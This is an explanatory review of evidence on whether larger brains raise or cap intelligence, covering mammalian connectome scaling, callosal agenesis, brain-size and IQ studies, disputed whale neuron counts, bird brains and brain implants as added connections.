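Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, studied a much wider range of animals. They used post-mortem scans of 201 brains from 12 major groups of mammals, with volumes from under 0.1 to about 1,600 cubic centimeters. They divided each brain into 200 regions and used an algorithm to group the regions into modules. The result depends on how large the algorithm lets modules be, so they ran it at hundreds of settings and recorded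 how often each pair of regions was placed in the same module.

Larger brains were more clearly modular. The correlation between brain volume and the density of links within modules was 0.47, on a scale where 1 would mean that ranking the brains by either measure gives the same order. Modules were also more compact in larger brains, with nearby regions more likely to belong to the same module. In larger brains, a greater share of the longest 5 percent of links connected different modules, though that correlation was weaker, at 0.35. This pattern would be expected under the counterargument if larger brains used scarce long fibers to hold their modules together.

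The correlations allow for considerable differences between brains of equal size. Puxeddu and colleagues also tested whether shared ancestry alone could explain the trends. When they corrected for it, some trends weakened, but all remained statistically significant.

They then modeled communication as routing, in which a signal takes the shortest path to its destination, and as diffusion, in which it spreads along all available paths. Smaller brains were relatively better suited to routing and larger ones to diffusion, although routing performed better in all of them. Under both models, physical distance and the borders between modules restricted communication more in larger brains. These results describe the wiring diagram, and Puxeddu and colleagues had no recordings of brain activity to show which method real signals use. They call their explanation for the shift in balance speculative.

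An earlier study of the same collection of scans, *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (Assaf, Bouznach and colleagues, 2020), reconstructed the brain networks of 123 species. It reported that overall connectivity and wiring cost stay the same across mammals, regardless of brain size. The wiring cost must be relative to brain size, because a larger brain contains more wiring. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres had better connections within them.

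Tel Aviv University's *Global first at TAU* (2020), a press statement about the study, presents this as a universal law and defines connectivity as the number of synapses a message has to cross. Diffusion MRI can't show synapses, so the study must have counted steps between regions instead. A message can take the same number of steps in a bat and a dolphin but travel much farther in the dolphin, along links with a different capacity, so equal connectivity doesn't mean that signals arrive equally fast.

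The conserved step count is hard to reconcile with the longer paths in large primate brains. Different methods may explain some of the conflict. Ardesch and colleagues looked only within hemispheres and compared each network with random ones, while Assaf and colleagues measured the whole brain. But if a relatively small callosum goes with better connections inside each hemisphere, large primates should have shorter paths there, and Ardesch and colleagues found longer ones. Primates may be an exception to the pattern for mammals as a whole. At most, the evidence shows a modest loss of integration in large primate brains and no clear loss across mammals.

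Ardesch et al. and Puxeddu et al. divided every brain into the same number of regions, whatever its size. This makes the networks comparable, but it hides any steps that a larger brain adds by having more areas or columns. A fixed map of 200 regions can't test the log N / log k calculation, which describes what happens as N grows.

### What the scans can miss

Diffusion MRI shows some false connections and misses some real ones. Where fibers cross or run close together, a traced path can turn onto the wrong tract or stop early. The method also doesn't show which way signals travel, and it has trouble detecting the short U-shaped fibers that connect neighboring parts of the cortex. Rosen and Halgren suggest that these short fibers occupy about 95 percent of the boundary between gray and white matter. A network built from these scans therefore leaves out much of the brain's local wiring.

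Thin long-distance links are also easy to miss in scans. If packed as densely as axons in the callosum, the 6,200 axons of a median link within a hemisphere would form a bundle about 0.15 millimeters across. Ardesch and colleagues scanned living people using measuring blocks, or voxels, 2 millimeters wide. The bundle would fill about 0.4 percent of a voxel's face, and the signal from other fibers there could easily hide it.

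This matters for comparisons because a human voxel in that study held about 300 times as much tissue as a galago voxel. Both brains were about the same number of voxels wide, so the scans were equally sharp relative to brain size. But axons don't thicken in proportion to the brain, so a bundle with the same number of fibers would be harder to detect in the human scan. Ardesch and colleagues tested whether resolution affected their results and concluded that it didn't explain them.

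Scan quality also varied with brain size, so their effects are hard to separate. Ardesch and colleagues used scans of dead specimens in 128 directions for most of the monkeys and the galago, but scans in only 30 to 60 directions for the great apes and humans. Using fewer directions makes crossing fibers harder to tell apart, so some of the links that seem to be missing in large brains may exist but not appear in the scans. In the mammal collection, Puxeddu and colleagues report that scanning took about 48 hours in a 7-tesla scanner for a small brain and about 25 minutes in a weaker 3-tesla scanner for a large one. However, *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals*, which used the same scans, describes a single scanner and protocol.

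Tracer experiments avoid these problems. Researchers inject a dye that neurons carry along their axons, then find where it ends up. *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout* (2016) used tracers in mice and macaques and predicted that long-distance links could be very weak in the much larger human cortex. Nobody can inject tracers into living people, so this remains an extrapolation, but it comes from a different method and agrees with the primate scans. The evidence that callosal size declines doesn't depend on streamlines either. Together, these results make it likely that large primate brains have sparser long-range connections, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

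### Specialization as a cost or a gain

Ardesch and colleagues found that the wiring of the two hemispheres was less alike in larger brains. They matched each region with its mirror image on the other side and calculated the average difference in the strengths of their connections. The trend remained after they adjusted for the number and strength of connections.

One interpretation is that scarce, slow long-distance links force large brains to specialize. Ringo and his colleagues conjectured this about the two hemispheres. Ardesch and colleagues note that less redundant wiring may leave humans more vulnerable to strokes and some developmental disorders. The tracer study raises a similar concern about diseases that disrupt communication between regions, such as Alzheimer's. On this interpretation, modularity slows the loss of integration but doesn't prevent it, and it becomes less adequate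 as the brain grows.

Changeux and colleagues see much the same changes as a source of human ability. They propose that a larger primate brain, with more neurons and areas, sparser connections and stronger modules, could support language and abstract thought without many new genes. More areas can represent more kinds of information, and larger networks can store more patterns in computer models of memory. Local specialization may also let several processes run at once without interfering. Changeux and colleagues call their proposal a working hypothesis and acknowledge that many parts are speculative.

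Comparisons with chimpanzees don't show which of the two accounts is right. *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* compared 114 matching regions and found 23 connections in humans that were absent in chimpanzees, 19 of them within a hemisphere. Of the six that only chimpanzees had, three were within a hemisphere. With so few connections, the difference in proportions could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference would fit both accounts, since new links within a hemisphere could make up for a weak callosum or improve what the hemisphere does by itself.

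Both accounts could be partly right. A shortage of long links may first have pushed functions into one hemisphere, where natural selection then improved them. In that case, the shortage would be a real drawback without making the larger brain less able overall. It is also unclear whether modularity makes a brain more or less vulnerable to damage. Puxeddu and colleagues point out that modules can make a network more resilient, presumably because a fault in one is less likely to spread, but a specialized region with no counterpart in the other hemisphere is harder to replace.

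None of these studies measured behavior, so they can't show whether greater specialization raised or lowered ability. A better test would compare animals with brains of similar size but different degrees of modularity or asymmetry, or study people who lack some of the usual connections. If integration between the hemispheres limits ability as strongly as the cost account implies, people born without a corpus callosum should have severe and general difficulties.

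## Ability compared with brain size and connection in animals and people

People born without a corpus callosum have difficulties, but these aren't always severe or general. The condition, callosal agenesis, occurs in roughly one birth in 4,000. Some people with it have intellectual disability, epilepsy or other brain malformations. Others score in the normal range on intelligence tests, and a few learn they have it only from a brain scan done for another reason.

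Tyszka, Kennedy and colleagues (2011) scanned eight adults of normal intelligence who were born without any corpus callosum, along with eight matched controls, in *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum*. They measured how strongly resting activity was correlated between mirror-image regions of the two hemispheres. The correlation was as strong in the adults without a callosum as in the controls. Signals presumably crossed between the hemispheres by smaller routes, such as the anterior commissure, or through structures below the cortex.

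*The Neuropsychological Syndrome of Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum* (Brown and Paul, 2019) describes three core problems: reduced transfer of sensory and motor information between the hemispheres, slower thinking, and difficulty with complex reasoning and unfamiliar problems. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems should suffer if intelligence depends on neuronal integration, so the third problem gives that premise some support. But the impairment is only partial, even though the corpus callosum, the largest connection in the brain, is missing.

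These samples can't give the average effect of agenesis, because researchers recruit diagnosed adults who can lie still in a scanner and finish long tests, which leaves out the most disabled people and those who never get a diagnosis. The samples do show what a brain can achieve if it develops without a callosum. Ardesch and colleagues' primate data suggest that a brain at Hofman's peak would have a callosal shortfall, but one far smaller than a missing callosum, so the shortage of fibers alone seems unlikely to cripple such a brain. The samples don't test the effect of longer signal delays, because agenesis doesn't make a brain wider.

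### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann et al., 2019) compared brain scans of six adults who had this operation as children with scans of six controls, taken on the same machine, and of 1,482 people from an existing collection.

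Brain regions that normally work together, such as those involved in vision or attention, were as strongly coupled within the remaining hemisphere as in the controls. Coupling between different networks was much stronger in almost all of the six. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that this extra coupling may be part of how the brain reorganizes itself. They measured correlated activity rather than nerve fibers, so the scans don't show that new connections had grown.

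The six adults had good language skills and functioned unusually well, so they don't represent everyone who has the operation. Patients usually keep a weak hand and arm on the side opposite the surgery and lose half their field of vision. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) found that IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with scores from before and after surgery. Many of these children had scored well below average before the operation and still did afterward. A stable score is also less surprising when the lost hemisphere was already diseased and its seizures were disrupting the healthy one.

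A person can hold a conversation and live independently with about half the usual cortex. This counts against any simple rule that ability is proportional to brain volume or to the number of long-distance connections. But it is weak evidence about any upper limit on ability, since a brain that copes with losing tissue might still benefit from having more.

### Brain volume and test scores

Larger samples have lowered the estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence, and Scientific American's range of 0.3 to 0.4 now looks high. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. At that correlation, brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores, and a person whose brain is one standard deviation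 larger than average would be expected to score about 3.6 IQ points above average.

Pooled estimates depend on which studies researchers include and how they combine them. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation in hundreds of defensible ways. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective publication had probably inflated earlier estimates. In their 2015 meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.30 in published results but 0.17 in unpublished ones.

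Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* by registering their analysis plan in advance. They used data from 13,608 adults over 40 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and adjusted for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry. Brain volume correlated at 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test and at 0.12 with years of education.

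The reasoning test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Scores from the same people on different occasions correlated at just 0.60 to 0.69, and this noise weakens any correlation with brain size. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into a single measure of general ability. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that this measure correlated with brain size at 0.276 in 18,426 people. A reanalysis by Gignac and Bates found a correlation of 0.39 in the studies with the best tests, but those studies were few and small. The true correlation is probably between 0.2 and 0.4, and results from the large samples suggest it is in the lower half of that range.

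Nave and colleagues report that gray matter accounted for most of the relation between brain size and test scores. If a shortage of long-distance wiring were the main limit on human intelligence, white matter volume should predict scores at least as well as gray matter volume. The comparison is only suggestive, because people with more gray matter usually have more white matter, and white matter volume is a poor measure of the signals its fibers carry.

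Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of brain structure and connectivity compensate for the difference in size. If so, any limit that brain volume sets on intelligence would also depend on those features.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

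A correlation between brain size and ability across a population could arise because children in richer or better-nourished families grow larger brains and also get better schooling. Comparing siblings removes these differences, because full siblings share parents and usually a household. Each sibling inherits a random half of each parent's genes.

In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) studied 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, many of them siblings. Within families, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. For head circumference, the correlation was almost the same, 0.19, in a separate sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 participants did not find this tendency, perhaps because a correlation this weak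 is easy to miss in a small sample.

Sibling comparisons make a purely social explanation unlikely, but they don't isolate the effect of brain size, because a childhood illness can affect both brain growth and test scores in one sibling, and a gene can enlarge the brain and separately change how its neurons work. Lee and colleagues also compared genetic variants associated with head size and with education, and found a pattern consistent with head size affecting education. That method relies on assumptions, so a modest causal effect of brain size is likely but not proven.

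This evidence doesn't show the brain size at which ability would stop rising. A causal effect at 1,400 cubic centimeters means that ability is still rising with size at that point, other things being equal, but it could stop rising at a slightly larger size.

### Whether the relation flattens at the top

A correlation coefficient measures how closely data fit a straight line, so it can miss a curve that levels off among the largest brains. A slight curve would be hard to detect even in the UK Biobank sample. Suppose brain volume averages roughly 1,400 cubic centimeters, with a standard deviation of roughly 130, and correlates at 0.19 with IQ. A straight line predicts that people with brains of 1,790 cubic centimeters, three standard deviations above average, score 8.6 points above the mean. If ability instead rises with the logarithm of volume, so that returns diminish, the prediction is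 7.5 points.

About 18 people in a sample of 13,608 would have brains that large, and the standard error of their average score would be about 3.5 points, which is far too large to detect a one-point difference. A statistical test using the whole sample would do better, but it would still find the bend only about one time in three. A complete halt at 1,600 cubic centimeters would be easier to detect, because roughly 840 people would have larger brains and they would average about 1.2 points less than the straight line predicts.

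No human sample includes brains close to 3,500 cubic centimeters, which is 16 standard deviations above the mean on the same round numbers. People with abnormally large brains wouldn't be a fair test, because the overgrowth is often part of a developmental disorder.

Human brain scans can still test one part of the argument. Jäncke and colleagues (1997), in *The relationship between corpus callosum size and forebrain volume*, measured 120 healthy young adults and found that corpus callosum size increased with about the two-thirds power of forebrain volume. A person whose forebrain is 20 percent larger than another's would therefore have a callosum only about 13 percent larger, or about 6 percent less callosum per unit of forebrain volume.

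People with larger brains have proportionally fewer links between their hemispheres, but they still score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average. Within the normal human range, any loss of integration is too small to cancel the gain from size. Hofman's argument requires the loss to outweigh the gain somewhere above that range, and these data can't show whether it does.

### Brains above the predicted peak

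Elephants and large whales have brains larger than the size at which Hofman expects a primate's capacity to peak. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) used the isotropic fractionator method, dissolving the tissue and counting nuclei, to count the cells in half the brain of one adult male African elephant, then doubled the result. The whole brain weighed 4,619 grams and contained 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures.

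Nearly all of those neurons, 97.5 percent, were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16.3 billion in humans. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the huge cerebellum processes sensation and movement in the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend almost any way. They also conclude that the number of cortical neurons best explains why humans outperform larger-brained animals.

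The elephant brain's proportions are very different from those Hofman's primate formula predicts for a brain of its size. Under the formula, white matter would take up nearly half of the brain, and everything outside the cortex would take up about 350 cubic centimeters. In the elephant, cortical white matter made up 30 percent of the brain's mass, less than the 35 percent Hofman reports for humans. The cerebellum, brainstem and other deep structures came to about 1,700 cubic centimeters, and they would exceed the predicted 350 even without the cerebellum.

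This shows that a mammal brain can grow past 3,500 cubic centimeters without leaving no room for the tissue below the cortex. It doesn't refute a model of primate brains, since elephants belong to a different branch of mammals. But neurons are sparse in the elephant's cortex, and an elephant has about eight times as much white matter per cortical neuron as a human, based on Hofman's figures for human white matter.

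There is less behavioral evidence for elephants' intelligence than their reputation suggests. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite experiments in which Asian elephants cooperated on a task and one recognized itself in a mirror, but the neuron count comes from an African elephant. Nobody has given elephants and great apes a matched set of tests broad enough to rank them, partly because elephants handle objects with their trunks and rely less on sight.

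Large brains don't all link their hemispheres in the same way. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, note that minke whales have a much larger corpus callosum than the toothed whales that anatomists have examined. Several toothed whales sleep with one hemisphere at a time, which suggests that their hemispheres are unusually independent. The weak link between hemispheres in toothed whales may therefore be an adaptation to life in the water rather than an unavoidable effect of brain size.

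### The dispute over whale neurons

The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has a brain of almost exactly the optimal size Hofman predicted. Mortensen and colleagues studied ten animals whose brains weighed 3,062 to 4,618 grams and averaged 3,608 grams, or about 3,500 cubic centimeters. They estimated that the neocortex has 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human number by the same method. If the number of cortical neurons determined intelligence across all mammals, pilot whales would be smarter than people.

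The whale study used stereology, in which a researcher samples intact tissue at random, counts the neurons inside small three-dimensional boxes and scales the count up to the full volume. The average count was 198 neurons per whale, so each one represented nearly 190 million others. Such a small count can still give a usable estimate if the sampling is truly random, because the statistical error on 198 is only about 7 percent.

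Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think the stereological numbers are far too high. They dissolved half the brain of one minke whale, including 148 separate blocks of cortex, and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain. An earlier stereological study had reported 12.8 billion for the same species. The lower figure fits the scaling rule for artiodactyls, the hoofed mammals most closely related to whales. For a brain of 3,608 grams, the rule gives about 3.5 billion cortical neurons, less than a tenth of Mortensen and colleagues' estimate.

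Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher earlier counts to undersampling. Neuron density varies across the whale cortex, and the earlier minke study sampled 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But undersampling alone should make some estimates too low and others too high. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion, so if the true number is near 3.5 billion, something must have biased the counts upward.

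The fractionator could be wrong too, because any neuron that fails to take up the antibody stain counts as another kind of cell. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their total of 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells is compatible with the earlier count of 98.2 billion glia, the brain's supporting cells. This is a loose check, because their total also includes the cells of blood vessels, and several billion unstained neurons would hardly change it.

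An old direct count in fin whale cortex gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, between the minke whale figures of about 2,400 by fractionator and 11,300 by stereology. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times* reports averages of roughly 11,000 to 20,000 for five toothed whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that these averages give too little weight to the thick outer layer of the cortex, where neurons are sparse.

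The lower figures seem more likely to be correct for the minke whale, because the team processed every block of the hemisphere and the result agrees with those for the whale's relatives. But one animal from one species can't show which figures are right for pilot whales, and one co-author helped invent the fractionator. The two approaches agree much better in humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons.

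| Species | Brain mass (g) | Cortical neurons (billions) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 | Fractionator, one animal |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | 37.2 | Stereology, ten animals |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | 3.5 | Predicted from the artiodactyl rule |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | Fractionator, one animal |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | Fractionator |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | Fractionator |

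Better counts wouldn't be enough to test the ceiling, because evidence about behavior is also missing. Mortensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the cognitive abilities of the long-finned pilot whale. Most experiments have used captive bottlenose dolphins, which can learn to interpret symbols, compare small numbers and respond to their own reflection. Paul Manger, a neuroanatomist and a co-author of the minke whale study, disputes that such results show whales and dolphins are more intelligent than other mammals.

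### Small brains with many neurons

Parrots and crows have considerable abilities despite their small brains. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the fractionator to count neurons in 28 bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. They also had a larger proportion of their neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

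A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium and a brain that weighs about 21 grams. A rhesus monkey has slightly fewer neurons in its cortex, but its brain is more than four times as heavy. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) compares the macaw's brain to an unshelled walnut and the monkey's to a lemon.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* tested eight hand-raised ravens on tasks adapted from a set designed for apes, including tests of quantities, cause and effect, and communication. Overall, the ravens performed about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans. The sample was small and unusual, and ravens and apes may still differ on harder tasks. Still, a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's more than 400, so the similarity is hard to explain if brain size determines ability.

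Neuron number doesn't fully explain ability either. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion in its cortex. Something else must help, such as better circuits or shorter distances between neurons. *Bird brains*, a commentary on this research, suggests that small, closely packed neurons communicate more easily and so process information faster, and that flight favored light, high-performing brains.

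Birds matter to the size argument mainly because some of them pack neurons closer together. A brain that packed neurons as densely as a macaw's could hold far more of them than a human brain before its fibers became as long as ours. Nobody has shown that such packing would work in a brain weighing a thousand grams. The largest parrot and crow brains weigh only a few tens of grams, and thin, closely packed fibers conduct slowly over long distances. A limit calculated from primates therefore applies to brains with primate-sized neurons, and the bird counts don't show how far smaller neurons would raise it.

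### The claim of a shared plateau

Another argument for a ceiling is based on the idea that elephants, whales and humans all stopped at similar numbers of neurons. On this view, three lineages with very different lives are unlikely to have done so by coincidence, so they must have met a common physical limit.

The counts don't support the starting point. Fractionator counts give humans about three times as many cortical neurons as elephants and five times as many as minke whales. The stereological count for pilot whales is more than twice the human number and almost seven times the elephant number. Whole-brain totals don't support it either, at 257 billion neurons in the elephant, 86 billion in humans and 57 billion in the minke whale.

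These differences are small compared with the range among all mammals, which runs from millions of cortical neurons to billions. But that is weak evidence for a plateau, because any list of only the largest-brained animals would look like a plateau on that scale, and the comparison includes only three lineages.

Even if the numbers were closer, food could explain them. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons in human evolution*, estimated that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or a little over 500 for a human. They calculated that a great ape on raw food can't eat for enough hours a day to support both a very large body and many more neurons. They propose that cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available, removed this limit for our ancestors. If that is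 right, diet kept primate brains well below any size limit that wiring would have imposed.

Energy may also limit the number of neurons in the brown bear, whose cortex has only about a quarter of the neurons expected for its mass. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues have speculated that bears lose neurons because they can't get enough energy, the same shortage that drives them to hibernate.

A large brain also takes a long time to grow, and mothers have to feed it through pregnancy and nursing. An elephant pregnancy lasts about 22 months and usually produces one calf. If growing extra neurons delayed breeding by a year or two, the trait would have to improve survival considerably to spread.

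Selection for intelligence may also have been weak in whales. Manger has proposed that they evolved large brains to produce heat, because water draws heat from a body about 90 times faster than air does. In minke whales, proteins thought to generate heat appear in about 56 percent of the glia in white matter and 36 percent of those in gray matter. These proteins don't prove that whale brains grew larger to produce heat, and many biologists favor a social explanation. But if Manger is right, whale brains stopped growing when they were warm enough, and we can't infer a limit on thinking from their neuron numbers.

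A limit on signal delay shared by all mammals would be hard to reconcile with the elephant. Its brain is about one and a half times as wide as ours, so signals have farther to travel between distant regions. If human brains had reached the longest delay a mammal can tolerate, an elephant would need faster axons than ours or would be past the limit.

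## Adding connections with implants and grafts

Fast axons are bulky, but a thin metal wire can carry an electrical signal 10 centimeters in far less than a microsecond. If evolution stopped adding long connections because they were too bulky or too slow, engineers might be able to add more by other means. This is the second main counterargument to a size limit, after modular wiring. It holds only if a shortage of connections limits human ability and a brain could learn to use extra ones.

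### Prosthetic connectivity

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), proposed connecting distant parts of one brain electronically. Surgeons would implant some electrodes that record from neurons and others that stimulate them. When a neuron near a recording electrode fired, the device would send the signal by wire or radio to stimulating electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The device would only relay signals, whereas an ordinary brain–computer interface sends them to a computer that interprets them.

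Benson-Tilsen's premise is that connectivity was a bottleneck in the evolution of the human brain. He points out that more than half of the cerebrum is white matter, slightly above the 48 percent that Ardesch and colleagues measured. This means long connections take up a lot of space, but not that adding more would make people smarter. If natural selection balanced the value of an extra axon against that of an extra neuron, a connection that took up no room would have some value, but perhaps very little. Benson-Tilsen leaves open what this trade-off implies. The test scores that Nave and colleagues analyzed give no sign that wiring is scarcer than neurons.

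He also considers the possibility that the brain already makes every connection it can use. There is some support for this in a 1990 study by Anthony-Samuel LaMantia and Pasko Rakic, which found that newborn rhesus monkeys have more than three times as many axons in the corpus callosum as adults. The monkey brain therefore discards most of these long connections as it develops. But many of the axons don't have myelin yet, so the brain may be removing them before they need more space and resources, rather than because they are useless.

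A second version of the proposal would link areas that have almost no direct connection, instead of strengthening existing routes. For example, it could send signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, to the visual cortex, which might learn to detect patterns in a person's thinking. Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands of links might be enough, compared with millions for the first version. Nobody knows whether the visual cortex would detect anything useful in such signals.

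He calls all of this speculation and advises against trying it without much more study. He would want many animal trials first, and then only a few new connections switched on at a time, so that the brain could adapt and any problems would appear while they were still small. He also worries that the electrodes could cause damage, and says that losing, for example, 0.1 percent of cortical neurons might be too much. The cortex has 16.3 billion neurons, so that would be about 16 million cells. An implant with a million links would kill that many if each link killed 16 neurons.

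### The exocortex

An implant could also connect the brain to additional processing outside it. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) called such a device an exocortex, a prosthetic extension that would work with the brain as closely as parts of the brain work with each other. They were mainly interested in using it to join several people's minds, but it is also relevant to brain size because an exocortex doesn't have to fit inside the skull.

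Their proposal rests on three assumptions about the cortex:

1. Most cortical areas run variations of one basic algorithm, so engineers wouldn't have to copy hundreds of different ones.
2. Neuroscientists already understand fairly well how the cortex processes information and directs attention.
3. The cortex can move information from one area to another, so an exocortex could gradually take over some of its work.

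The first assumption has the best evidence. The auditory cortex of young animals developed visual representations after surgeons rerouted visual signals to it. Adults can also learn to see, in a limited way, through a device that turns camera images into touch on the tongue. But Sotala and Valpola concede that adult cortex loses much of this flexibility. An adult who loses the area responsible for color vision may never see color again, although a young child with the same damage would probably recover the ability.

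For the second assumption, they rely on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favor one of them, until most areas represent the same object or event. An exocortex would have to work the same way and have enough connections for it and the brain to influence each other. This is a more useful criterion than an axon count, but no one has built a device that meets it, and the theory is far from a specification for artificial cortex.

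Sotala and Valpola base the third assumption partly on memory, which at first depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and later depends more on the cortex. They also cite a case in which the remaining cortex compensated for a gradual loss of tissue. In both examples living tissue takes over from other living tissue, so they are weak evidence that a machine could do the same.

Sotala and Valpola compare the connection needed to join two brains with the corpus callosum, which they put at 200 to 250 million axons. They expect it to require a similar order of magnitude, "probably at least millions." At the time, people had received implants with about a hundred electrodes, and they describe the remaining work as a matter of scaling up.

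### What human implants can do

Most brain implants in trials today read from the motor cortex so that people with paralysis can speak or use a computer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of everyday use. The participant has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words per minute, roughly a third of the speed of ordinary conversation, and rated 92 percent of the decoded sentences as at least mostly correct.

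Neuralink's N1 implant is about as wide as a US quarter and has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of threads, according to Fortune (2024). Neuralink reports a record of 11.32 bits per second for cursor control, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarizes the company's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits per second for an able-bodied person with a mouse. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had permitted a pivotal trial, the kind meant to support an application to sell the device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people have implants so far.

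| Implant | Electrodes per person | People | Time since implantation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | about 1,000 | over 30 | since January 2024 for the first | Cursor control at up to 11.32 bits per second |
| Arrays used by Card and colleagues | 256 | 1 | 22.6 months | Speech at 56 words per minute |
| Arrays in a Pittsburgh participant | 304 | 1 | 9 years | Usable signals from the motor cortex |
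| Stentrode | 16 | 5 | 1 year | Signals that distinguish rest from attempted movement |

The Pittsburgh figures come from *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* and the Stentrode figures from *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*. The Stentrode sits in a large vein above the cortex, so it doesn't pierce brain tissue, but it has far fewer channels. Another company, Paradromics (2026), announced in September that its first long-term participant had used its implant to speak in real time.

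Implanted electrodes haven't always stayed in place. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент*, citing a 2024 Wall Street Journal story, reports that only about 15 percent of the N1's 64 threads stayed in place in the first participant, Noland Arbaugh. His brain had moved up to three times as much as the company expected. Neuralink planned to insert later threads 8 millimeters deep instead of 3 to 5. Software changes restored much of Arbaugh's control even though most of his threads no longer worked, so performance is not proportional to the number of working electrodes.

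The threads take up little space. If each were as thick as a hair, about 0.1 millimeters, 64 of them inserted to a depth of 8 millimeters would occupy 4 cubic millimeters. That is about 0.004 cubic millimeters per electrode, or 50 times the volume of an axon 1 micrometer thick and 10 centimeters long. Real threads are thinner than a hair, so these figures are upper bounds. They suggest that any saving in space would come mainly from running the long part of the connection outside the brain, since the electrodes can easily be bulkier than the axons.

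Implants that write to the brain are less advanced than those that read from it. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* reports that stimulating the cortex produced sensations of touch in three people with spinal cord injuries. Adding connections with implants would require both reading and writing, in areas that engineers understand much less well than those for movement and touch.

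### A thousand channels and 200 million axons

A chip that Neuralink described in 2021 handles 1,024 electrodes in an area of 5 by 4 millimeters. Each artificial link needs one electrode to record and another to stimulate, so an implant with one such chip could make at most 512 one-way links, or one for about every 390,000 axons in a callosum of 200 million. Matching the callosum would take about 390,000 chips, with a total area of nearly 8 square meters, about 39 times the surface area of the human cortex.

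Progress toward this scale has been slow. The 2006 array that Sotala and Valpola cite had 96 electrodes, and the first person received an N1 in 2024. Between those devices, the number of electrodes doubled about every five years. At the same rate, reaching a million links would take nearly 60 more years. Two devices don't make a reliable trend, and companies now have much more money to spend, but "merely scaling up" understates the size of the gap.

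Electrode channels also work differently from axons. An axon carries the output of one neuron and branches to particular cells, where each synapse can strengthen or weaken separately. A stimulating electrode activates whatever neurons or fibers are close enough. A recording electrode may pick up several neurons, and several electrodes may pick up the same one, so counting channels can overstate the number of independent signals. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces*, for instance, five neighboring electrodes all detected the same eight neurons.

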